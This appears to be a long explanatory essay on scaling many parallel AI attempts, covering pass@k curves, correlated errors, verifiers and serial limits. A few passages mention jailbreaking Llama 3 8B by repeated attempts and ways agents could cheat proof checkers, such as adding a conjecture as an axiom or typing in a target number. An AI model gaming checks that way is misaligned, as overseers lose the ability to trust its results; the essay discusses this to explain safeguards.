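The exponent α determines how quickly extra attempts become less useful. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if α is 1, four times if it is 0.5 and 16 times if it is 0.25. The MATH results imply an α of about 0.5.

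Treating all problems as equally hard greatly overestimates how many of them repeated attempts will solve. According to Bay and Yearick, Llama 3 8B gets 27% of single attempts right on MATH. If every problem had that chance, 100 attempts would leave about one problem in 50 trillion unsolved, but the observed figure was 17%.

### When the law fails

Coverage can rise faster than a power law if the collection has no very hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues found this in data on jailbreaking, where people try to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Repeated attempts against Llama 3 8B succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the rise in coverage. If every attempt is certain to fail on some of the problems, coverage levels off below 100%.

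A curve can also look like a power law over the measured range and then bend beyond it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the law only applies once k is large, so a line fitted to the early attempts may have the wrong slope. They instead estimate how p varies across problems, assuming it follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and spend more attempts on the hardest problems. In their tests, this predicted coverage better than earlier methods.

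But the assumption about the distribution has to supply information that the data lacks. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that results from n attempts per problem can't in general determine coverage beyond n attempts, even with an unlimited number of problems. They construct two collections of problems that would produce the same pattern of successes in 64 attempts per problem. Beyond that, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls slowly in one collection, as 1/(k + 1), and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

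They also checked how much this matters in practice, using data from *Large Language Monkeys*. With 16 attempts per problem, one could estimate the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts only to within a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty was often tiny, but a forecast based on the beta distribution could still be badly wrong. On GSM8K, by one measure, it understated the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85.

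Going from 10,000 attempts to a million is a slightly larger proportional increase than going from 16 to 1,000. The MATH sample had only 128 problems, so 98.44% coverage means Llama 3 solved 126 of them. The forecast of 99.87% coverage at a million attempts therefore depends on the other two, which it failed 10,000 times each. If its chance of solving each of those problems is one in 100,000 per attempt, a million attempts will almost certainly solve both, but if the chance is one in a billion, they will almost certainly solve neither.

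### The best score out of N attempts

Many problems have better and worse results instead of a single right answer. For example, one program can be faster than another, or one structure stiffer for its weight. For such problems, the gain from more attempts depends on how much the results vary in quality.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that one attempt scores more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among N independent attempts, the expected number above that mark is therefore about N × e^(−t²/2). The best attempt will usually be near the point where this number equals 1, which gives:

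t = √(2 ln N)

best of N ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The formula slightly overstates the gain because e^(−t²/2) is somewhat larger than the true chance. The table compares the formula with the exact average for a normal distribution.

| Attempts | Gain over the mean, by the formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0σ | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 4.3σ | 3.9σ |
| 1 million | 5.3σ | 4.9σ |
| 1 billion | 6.4σ | 6.1σ |

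Going from a million attempts to a billion takes a thousand times as much compute and raises the expected best result by about 1.2σ, the same gain as going from one attempt to five or six.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this formula on 12 long tasks, including writing fast GPU programs and formal proofs. About 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, worked independently on each task for 12 hours. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten agents should average about 70 points, and the measured average was 69.1. Across the 12 tasks, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did.

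The scores on other tasks were far from normally distributed. On a task that involved formalising a mathematical proof, single agents averaged 3.5 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The best of 100 scored 19.0, which is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, whereas a normal distribution would give 2.5. When most attempts fail and a few go much better, extra attempts are worth more than the formula implies. In an extreme case, where the chance of a result worth at least x falls as 1/x², the value of the best of N attempts grows with the square root of N, so a million attempts would produce a result about a thousand times as valuable as a typical one. Some research may be like this, but most benchmark scores have a maximum, so the gains from extra attempts level off sooner.

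Further attempts also add little when a model's results vary little from run to run. This was the case for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored high on these tasks.

### What the copies have in common

Everything so far assumes that the attempts are independent, and in one sense they are. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. The correlation between attempts at the same problem was about 0.0007 after accounting for the problem's difficulty. If you already know p, knowing that one copy failed gives you almost no help in predicting whether the next will fail.

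The trouble is that all the copies have the same p, and if they share a misconception that rules out the right answer, it is zero for every one of them. Let q be the chance that the copies share such a misconception about a new problem. If they don't, each attempt succeeds with chance p. Then:

coverage = (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With q at 40% and p at one in a thousand, coverage is 38% after 1,000 attempts and 60% after 10,000. It is still 60% after a billion, because the missing 40% comes from something every copy gets wrong.

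Something similar happens with scores. Let σ² be the total variance and ρ (rho) the part of it that all copies share on a given problem. Only the remaining part varies between copies, so only that part gives anyone a choice. On average over many problems:

best of N ≈ μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × √(2 ln N)

If a million copies share half their variance, they gain 3.4σ instead of 4.9σ, about as much as 2,000 independent attempts would. If they share 90%, they gain 1.5σ, about as much as ten.

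Correlation between attempts reduces their value most when people average the answers. The average of N estimates is then only as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two estimates. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, so with ρ at 0.1, a billion estimates are worth ten independent ones. Bay and Yearick note that this limit applies to averages, not to the chance of finding at least one correct answer.

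### How alike the answers are

For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. With a correlation of 0.906, averaging any number of answers from one model reduces error no more than averaging about 1.1 independent answers would.

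Combining 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and free of shared bias, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%. The models were small, their reasoning modes were turned off, and the questions asked for quantities, which tests knowledge more than search. On a problem where copies can explore different methods, their errors would probably be less correlated than these were.

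Larger commercial models also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, so further progress may not fix this.

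In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

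The evidence on open-ended tasks is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were, with higher scores for closer meanings. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

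Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the 0.8 similarity threshold is too easy to reach. Because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded it even when they expressed different ideas. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for shared topic and format.

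Their own test with 15 newer models also produced mostly rivers, in 80.5% of 750 answers, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers, calligraphers and more than 30 other comparisons. This is encouraging for anyone running many copies. A user who asks once will probably miss an idea that appears in 1% of answers, but a thousand attempts would produce it about ten times, even if most of the others repeat the same answer.

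### Making the attempts differ

The simplest way to make attempts more varied is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 changed the error on Fermi questions by about 1% at most. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2.0 and used a method called min-p, which is meant to keep the text coherent, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reply that min-p doesn't increase diversity at all. If they are right, this result is weak evidence about whether other methods could.

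The researchers found that changing the prompt works better and reliably makes the answers more varied, but it is less clear whether it makes any of them better. On the Fermi questions, giving each copy a different prompt improved the combined estimate, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompts tried. OpenAI's instructions in the Cycle Double Cover run, which kept most agents from hearing which approach looked best, were also meant to make the answers more varied, but nobody has reported what happens without them.

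Using different models is a direct way to get around a misconception that all copies of one model share. In the example with q at 40%, coverage can't exceed 60%. If a second model had equally common but unrelated misconceptions, both would be stuck on only 16% of problems and the limit would rise to 84%. The measurements above suggest that real models are much less independent. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error on Fermi questions by 6.6% compared with using each alone, but none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than the best single model.

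Mixing models makes more sense when only the best attempt counts. If someone divides a million attempts evenly among ten models, the best model still gets 100,000, and its expected best score falls only from 4.9 to 4.4 standard deviations above its mean. That is a small loss in exchange for the chance that another model can solve a problem it can't. Sometimes the other models add nothing, as in Epoch AI's original run on 68 Erdős problems, where the four models other than GPT-6 Astra solved none.

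A more ambitious remedy is evolutionary search, in which attempts deliberately build on earlier ones instead of being independent. Copies produce a batch of candidates, a program scores them, and the next batch consists of variations on the best. Suppose a million attempts are arranged as 1,000 rounds of 1,000. The best of 1,000 is on average 3.2σ above the mean. If each new batch varied around the previous best as widely as the first batch varied around its mean, every round would add another 3.2σ, for a theoretical total of 3,200σ, compared with 4.9σ for the best of a million independent attempts.

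On any real problem, improvements get harder to find. Each round also has to wait for the one before, and the method needs a score that rewards partial progress. The evidence is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, groups of ten agents that could read one another's discoveries usually scored higher than the best of ten separate agents. But agents that could build only on their own earlier work soon got stuck. On the machine-learning task, working for 12 hours instead of six raised their average score from 52.0 to 52.7. By the normal formula, a second separate six-hour attempt would have raised the expected best score by more than six points.

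In the study of sequential and parallel attempts described earlier, models that saw their previous solutions also tried a narrower range of new ones. An evolutionary search therefore probably needs to maintain several unrelated lines of candidates, so some of its copies will always be working on ideas that currently look worse.

### Testing the curves at a million attempts

The one precedent for a search this large is AlphaCode, an earlier system for competitive programming. Brown and colleagues mention that it kept improving up to a million attempts per problem. This is weak evidence for a general law because it comes from one system on one kind of problem.

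The most informative experiment would be to run more attempts on problems that no copies have solved yet. In the *Large Language Monkeys* data, Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems, so the share it would solve within a million attempts each could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. Researchers could give it up to a million attempts at each of the 87, stopping early on any problem it solves several times. At 1,000 tokens per attempt and $0.10 per million tokens, a million attempts would cost about $100, so all 87 problems would cost less than $9,000. Someone would have to inspect the rare successes, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

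If the exponentiated power law holds, the logarithm of coverage will keep shrinking towards zero by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. If going from 100,000 to a million attempts solves hardly any new problems, coverage has levelled off. For tasks with scores, the same run could record the best score at each power of ten and plot it against √(2 ln N). A straight line would support the formula for normally distributed scores, and a line that bends upwards would mean that excellent results are more common than under a normal distribution.

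Doing this with the newest models on open research problems would be far more expensive. At Epoch AI's limit of $300 per attempt, a million attempts at a single Erdős problem would cost up to $300 million. Researchers could lower the cost by allowing each attempt only a few thousand tokens, which would also make successes rare enough to test the curve at very large numbers of attempts. But as Singh and Singh point out, changing the limit changes the measured success rate, so a curve from very short attempts might not apply to copies that run for days.

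## Telling the correct answer from the wrong ones

An unsolved problem has no answer key, so the success of a search by many copies is limited by how accurately a check can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a million copies each propose an answer and exactly one is right. A verifier that always passes a right answer and passes only 0.1% of wrong ones will still let through about 1,000 wrong answers, so anyone who picks at random from the answers that pass has about a 0.1% chance of getting the right one.

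Running more copies doesn't improve the odds that an answer that passes is right. A billion copies would produce about 1,000 right answers and a million wrong ones that pass, which is still 1,000 wrong answers for every right one. A better verifier that passed only one wrong answer in a million would make the odds about even. Adding a second check that also passes 0.1% of wrong answers would do just as well, provided its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

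Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, τ (tau) the share of correct answers that the verifier passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. An attempt is correct and passes with chance a = τp. It passes, rightly or wrongly, with chance s = τp + f(1 − p). If someone picks at random among the answers that pass, then after N attempts:

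chance of success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first part is the share of passing answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second part is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

With few attempts, a mediocre verifier is nearly as good as a perfect one. Iyengar proves that passing wrong answers lowers the chance of success by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the fraction of wrong answers the verifier passes. If f is 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point for ten attempts, but for 1,000 attempts the limit is 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. If a problem needs a million attempts, the verifier has to pass fewer than about one wrong answer in a million.

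### Kinds of verifier

Few checks are that reliable. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The costs and times are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary a lot within each row.

| Verifier | Cost of one check | Time | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | cents or less | seconds to minutes | almost none, if the statement is right |
| Software tests | cents or less | seconds to minutes | passes programs that fail on untested inputs |
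| Model judge | up to the cost of an attempt | seconds to minutes | passes many plausible wrong answers |
| Simulation | cents to thousands of dollars | seconds to weeks | passes designs that depend on something it leaves out |
| Human experts | hundreds of dollars or more | hours to months | overlook mistakes and disagree with one another |
| Physical experiment | hundreds to millions of dollars | days to years | noise and chance results |

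A proof checker such as Lean is the best verifier wherever it applies, but even this needs protection against cheating. Adamczewski and Bloom list ways an agent could cheat, such as adding the conjecture as an axiom or redefining one of its terms to make the conjecture trivially true. Their checker, Comparator, accepts only the exact statement they supplied and runs every step of the proof through Lean's core program again. People still have to trust that core program, Comparator and the sandbox it runs in. A loophole that a single attempt would probably miss is much more dangerous when there are a million attempts and any proof that passes the checker is accepted.

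Two good checkers can also disagree. In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), language models tried to prove or disprove 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number patterns. One checker accepted Claude Opus 4.8's proofs for 147 of them. A second checker, Comparator, rejected the proofs for five of those 147, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted proofs for two other conjectures on which the first checker had run out of computing resources. Successful proofs cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model, so paying a mathematician for an hour to read one would have cost more than finding it.

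The solution to some problems is an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a graph with certain properties. An ordinary program can check such an object, but most open problems require a proof of a general statement. The checking programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from an earlier collection because their verifiers weren't reliable enough. Another collection, HorizonMath, accepts a formula if its value matches a known number to many digits. A copy could pass by typing in the number itself, so HorizonMath uses a language model to catch this.

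The speed of verification also matters when there are a million candidates. In a call on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Epoch AI asks for new problems whose solutions a laptop can verify in under an hour. At a full hour each, one laptop would take 114 years to check a million candidates, so many copies of the verifier would have to run in parallel.

Review by human experts is the slowest way to check most mathematics. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees per submission. At that rate, a million submissions would need more than two million reviews. OpenAI's October release was far smaller, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that mathematicians still had to assess it. According to thezvi's *New Math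 from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Three of the 722 manuscripts have since been withdrawn, it reports, all from the group without Lean proofs.

### Why a weaker model may never catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave the first full account of how an imperfect verifier affects the results of repeated attempts. They argue that on some tasks, even with unlimited computing power, a weak, cheap model can't match a strong one by trying again until its answer passes, as many people had hoped it could.

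The experiments used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers had written larger test sets for the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and treated a program as correct if it passed the larger set. Models of varying ability wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A weak model's program also removed everything after the decimal point in each number, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

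Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Suppose a weak model's passing programs are right 80% of the time. With unlimited attempts it will eventually pass the tests on every task, but it will still be right on only 80% of them. If a stronger model is right 85% of the time on its first try, no number of copies of the weak model will match it. Several models in the experiment could not match a single try by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, however many attempts they made.

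The paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how the ceiling arises. The paper classes 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy and 42% as hard. The model's attempts are right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests catch three quarters of wrong programs, so a program that passes is right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. Even unlimited attempts would therefore raise the model's accuracy only from 56% to 72%.

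If wrong programs do harm, it's better to stop much earlier. With the same figures, if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should give up after two failed attempts. By then there is a 97% chance that the task is hard, and on a hard task the next program to pass the tests is more likely to be wrong than right. When Stroebl and colleagues made the harm four times the benefit in their experiments, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

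These results are a strong argument against relying on weak tests, but they are less informative about tasks with good tests, because most of the effect came from tasks whose original tests were poor. The argument doesn't apply to proof checkers, which accept practically no wrong proofs. In formal mathematics, a weak model can therefore in principle catch up with a stronger one if it has some chance of finding the proof.

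### When to pay for checking instead of more attempts

Iyengar updates the argument with published data on 26 models and several real verifiers, and accounts for mistakes that different models share. On competition mathematics, mixing Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B would have produced a gain of five percentage points if their errors were independent, but the real gain was 1.6. The analysis also accounts for repeated mistakes in checking, because a judge fooled by an answer once will probably be fooled by it again.

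On HumanEval, stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests. The share that passed ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, because the two papers measure different things. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes far fewer. For example, if a model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 95% of its passing programs are right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, only 88% of its passing programs are right. A verifier that works well on today's model may therefore miss a much larger share of a better model's mistakes, so its error rate has to be measured again for the new model.

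The most useful test for deciding how to spend a budget comes from Iyengar, who used eight language models as judges. He compared one judgement per answer with a majority vote of nine, on mathematics problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Effect of nine judgements instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that pass | up 3% | up 7% |
| Wrong answers that pass | up 5% | down 25% |
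| Questions answered correctly, with 64 candidates each | almost no change | up 4.8 percentage points |

Extra judgements make the passing answers more reliable if they raise the pass rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. This happened on GPQA but not on MATH-500, where a single judgement already passed 51% of wrong answers and the vote passed 53%.

Those nine judgements cost money that could have paid for more attempts. When a judgement cost the same as an attempt, using only one per answer scored 2.6 points lower on GPQA than the best way to divide the same budget. Always using nine also scored lower than the best division, by 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA.

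A strict check is more useful when there are many attempts. One agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software issues with a single attempt at each. Submitting only the repairs that a model judge approved lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them. With four or more attempts, a fairly strict judge was worth using. Someone running a million copies can accept losing half of the correct answers if the check also removes nearly all of the wrong ones.

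Iyengar recommends measuring the error rates on a small set of problems with known answers before dividing the budget. In tests on other problems from the same collections, the resulting division came within 0.8 points of the best possible one. This is harder for a famous unsolved problem, because any practice problems with known answers may be much easier. The largest data sets stop at 10,000 attempts, and the formula doesn't account for many copies submitting nearly the same wrong answer.

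### 2,616 solutions in a weekend

The website Left to Solve lets people set their own AI agents to work on open mathematical problems. Lean checks the submissions, so wrong proofs should be very rare. A student in France launched the site on 26 November 2026. Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve* puts the number of problems at more than 60,000. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* says the site reported 2,616 solved by the following Monday.

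But some of the proofs solve a different problem from the intended one. Someone has to translate each problem into Lean, and a small mistake can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator leaves out "greater than 2", an agent can disprove the statement by pointing to the number 2. Lean would correctly accept this, because the statement as written is false. Left to Solve has a separate category for solutions to wrongly stated problems, and others for known results and proofs awaiting review. Tom's Guide gives no count for each category, so it is unclear how many of the 2,616 are new solutions to the intended problems. Most come from the OEIS, where many conjectures have probably had little attention.

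Misstated problems are usually easier, as Adamczewski notes, so a large search will tend to settle a disproportionate share of them. Suppose 1% of 60,000 problems are misstated, and the agents settle half of those and 4% of the rest. About 11% of the roughly 2,700 solutions they report would be to misstated problems.

The actual share may be lower. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) had people review 44 OEIS conjectures that their system had settled, and the reviewers found none misstated. With only 44 cases, though, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, and statements about whole numbers are among the easiest to translate.

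The same system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, also settled nine of 353 statements of Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* explains that Lean checked each step as the agents worked and sent back error messages, while people checked only the finished results. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Whether another is resolved depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two remain open because the system settled only parts of one and a variant of the other.

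### Letting the copies do the checking

People who favour large numbers of copies can reply that copies can share the work of checking too. The nine judgements on GPQA support this, since they improved results even though the judges were ordinary language models. Copies can also reduce the work left for people. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which a model screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open before experts evaluated its output. The project produced 13 results, some of which were existing solutions the model had found in the literature.

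More elaborate checking doesn't always help. A method called Weaver combines the scores of many unreliable verifiers. The answer with the highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was right about 43% of the time, worse than a single judgement.

The main limit is that the judges share one another's mistakes, and often those of the model that wrote the answer. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. As the number of judgements grows, a majority vote ends up passing every wrong answer that fools a judge more than half the time. In an example from Iyengar, 60% of wrong answers each fool a judge 75% of the time, and the rest do so 5% of the time. A single judgement then passes 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over very many judgements passes 60%.

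Requiring all the judges to agree would be stricter. If ten judges decide independently, a wrong answer that each accepts 75% of the time would pass all ten only 6% of the time. A correct answer that each accepts 93% of the time would pass about half the time, which is acceptable if running more copies can replace the correct answers lost. But a wrong answer that every judge would accept will pass no matter how many judges there are.

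Copies are probably more useful when they turn an answer into something a more reliable verifier can check. Lean, which checked the Navier–Stokes proof, isn't affected by any model's misconceptions. People still have to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly, but that takes much less work than reading the whole proof. This approach isn't possible for every problem, and a model may have a correct argument that it can't translate into a form the verifier can check.

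For software, copies could write more tests. Stroebl and colleagues left open how well this would work. It could fail because a model that writes a program without handling decimals may also leave decimals out of the tests.

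## Problems that more copies cannot speed up

Even with a perfect verifier, a million copies would finish some problems barely sooner than a thousand would. Some of these problems consist of steps that have to happen in order. Others have so many candidate answers that even a billion copies would get through a negligible share of them, or need tests that take months in the physical world. There are ways around all of these obstacles, but they work much better on some problems than on others.

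### Amdahl's law

In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl of IBM argued against relying on machines with many processors. He estimated that 40% of the instructions computers carried out were housekeeping, such as managing data, and this work seemed to need to run in sequence. Engineers might halve that share, but he doubted they could cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would then limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

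The paper contains no formula, but the usual version of Amdahl's law is short. If a share s of the job has to happen in order, and N copies divide the rest evenly, then:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

However large N becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/s.

| Serial share of the job | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1 million copies | 1 billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
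| 1% | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 9,900 | 500,000 | 999,000 |

If 1% of a job has to be done in sequence, a million copies can finish it at most 100 times faster than one copy, and a thousand copies can already finish it 91 times faster. For a million copies to reach even half of their ideal speedup, no more than about one millionth of the work can be sequential. In a job that would take one copy a century, that is 53 minutes of work.

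*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) is the standard reply to Amdahl's argument. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three engineering simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Serial work made up 0.4% to 0.8% of each program, so Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of about 110 to 200, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021.

The formula was correct, but the group had made the simulations bigger to suit the machine, as users do when they choose a finer grid. Serial work such as loading the program took about as long as before, while the parallel part grew with the number of processors. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the speedup for the enlarged job is N + (1 − N) × s′. With s′ at 1%, a million copies do about 990,000 times as much work as one copy in the same time.

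How much extra copies help depends largely on whether the job can grow. A website with 60,000 open mathematical problems can keep more copies busy until the problems run out. A single conjecture stays the same size, but the search for its proof can grow, because extra copies can try more approaches in the same four days. That improves the chance of finding a proof. However, if every proof takes at least three days of consecutive steps, no number of copies can finish one by the second day.

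### Problems that may be inherently serial

Amdahl's law treats the serial share of a task as fixed, but a better method can sometimes shrink it. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) use sorting as an example in *Limits to Parallel Computation*. Suppose many processors each sort part of a list of a million items, then merge the sorted parts in pairs. One processor has to do the final merge alone, going through all million items while the others wait.

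The alternative is to give every pair of items its own processor, which records which of the two is larger. Counting the comparisons in which an item is larger gives its position in the sorted list. Processors can total a million results in about 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, so the whole sort takes a few dozen steps. Sorting a million items this way requires a trillion processors, but it avoids the long wait at the end.

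Computer scientists describe this with two classes of problems. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NC contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of n, with a number of processors that grows as a power of n. Sorting is in NC, but nobody knows whether every problem in P is.

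The most likely exceptions are the *P-complete* problems. The best known is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its inputs. Each gate can be evaluated only after the gates that feed it. Computers working in parallel can quickly translate any problem in P into a circuit of this kind, so a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would provide one for every problem in P. Most experts doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't, and whether P equals NC is still an open question. Greenlaw and colleagues write that "we know of no provably inherently sequential problem".

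Extra processors can still speed up a P-complete problem. One processor needs a trillion steps to evaluate a circuit with a million levels of a million gates each. A million processors can evaluate one level at a time and finish in a million steps, which is a perfect speedup. Adding another million wouldn't make it faster. The theory makes it unlikely that anyone can get a problem like this down to a few dozen steps, but it doesn't rule out speedups as large as the one from a million copies.

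Whether more copies help also depends on the exact task. Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting, a common way to solve a set of linear equations, is P-complete, but another method solves the same equations in NC. Packing items into boxes by always taking the largest remaining item first is also P-complete, but fast parallel methods can find a good approximate answer.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easier to parallelize. Suppose a program goes through the points of a network in a fixed order and keeps each point that has no link to one it has already kept. Unless P equals NC, no fast parallel algorithm can even roughly estimate how many points the program keeps.

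### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to AI in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems change, requires more computation in sequence, not just more in parallel.

Under one definition, a problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a width that grows only as a power of the input size and a depth (the longest chain of gates) that grows only as a power of the input size's logarithm. A problem is inherently serial if no such circuit exists. For example, in an easy Sudoku you can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may need as much computing in total as a single hard one, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

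They propose four kinds of problem as inherently serial:

- **Cellular automata.** These are rows of cells that change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One of them, Rule 110, has only eight entries in its rule table, but it can carry out any computation, so there is probably no general shortcut to the millionth row.
- **Many-body mechanics.** Colliding billiard balls can also act as a computer, so predicting exactly where they end up should be just as serial.
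- **Sequential decisions.** The value of an action can depend on a long series of later events.
- **Mathematical questions.** Each calculation may need the result of an earlier one.

The argument is strongest for cellular automata and mechanics, where it follows from the standard belief that some problems in P are inherently serial. For mathematics it rests more on an analogy. A school word problem resembles a small circuit, but the theory is about what happens as circuits grow, and most school problems have only a few steps. Liu and colleagues also note that their arguments concern the worst case, so a parallel method might handle most cases people care about, or give a good enough approximation.

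Liu and colleagues have a new theorem about diffusion models, which most people know as image generators. These models start with random noise and remove it over many steps. They prove that if the underlying network has a fixed depth, the model can only solve problems that a constant-depth circuit could solve, even with infinitely many steps and even though the process looks like serial computation.

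Roughly, this is because the output settles quickly. After T steps, its distance from the final result is at most proportional to 1/T, so a fixed number of steps gets close enough. A fixed number of passes through a network of fixed depth still adds up to a fixed depth. In practice, image generation stops improving at about 300 steps. The theorem doesn't cover answers whose complexity grows with the problem, or networks trained badly or for a different purpose.

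A language model that writes out its reasoning avoids this limit because each token can depend on all the earlier ones, so a longer chain of reasoning adds serial steps. Running more copies in parallel does not add serial steps.

### One long chain or many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that measures how many short chains of reasoning it takes to replace a long one. The model is given a list of links in a network and has to identify which of two endpoints connects to the starting point. The route passes through d junctions. At each junction, the model can take a path of length l or one twice as long, without having determined which is shorter.

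In the mathematical model of the task, a chain that can visit slightly more than 2 × l × d points nearly always succeeds when there are many junctions. A chain limited to slightly less than 1.5 × l × d points does barely better than a coin toss, even though the shortest route is only l × d points long. The number of these shorter chains needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. In experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, there was also a range of chain lengths where slightly shorter chains needed many more attempts to compensate.

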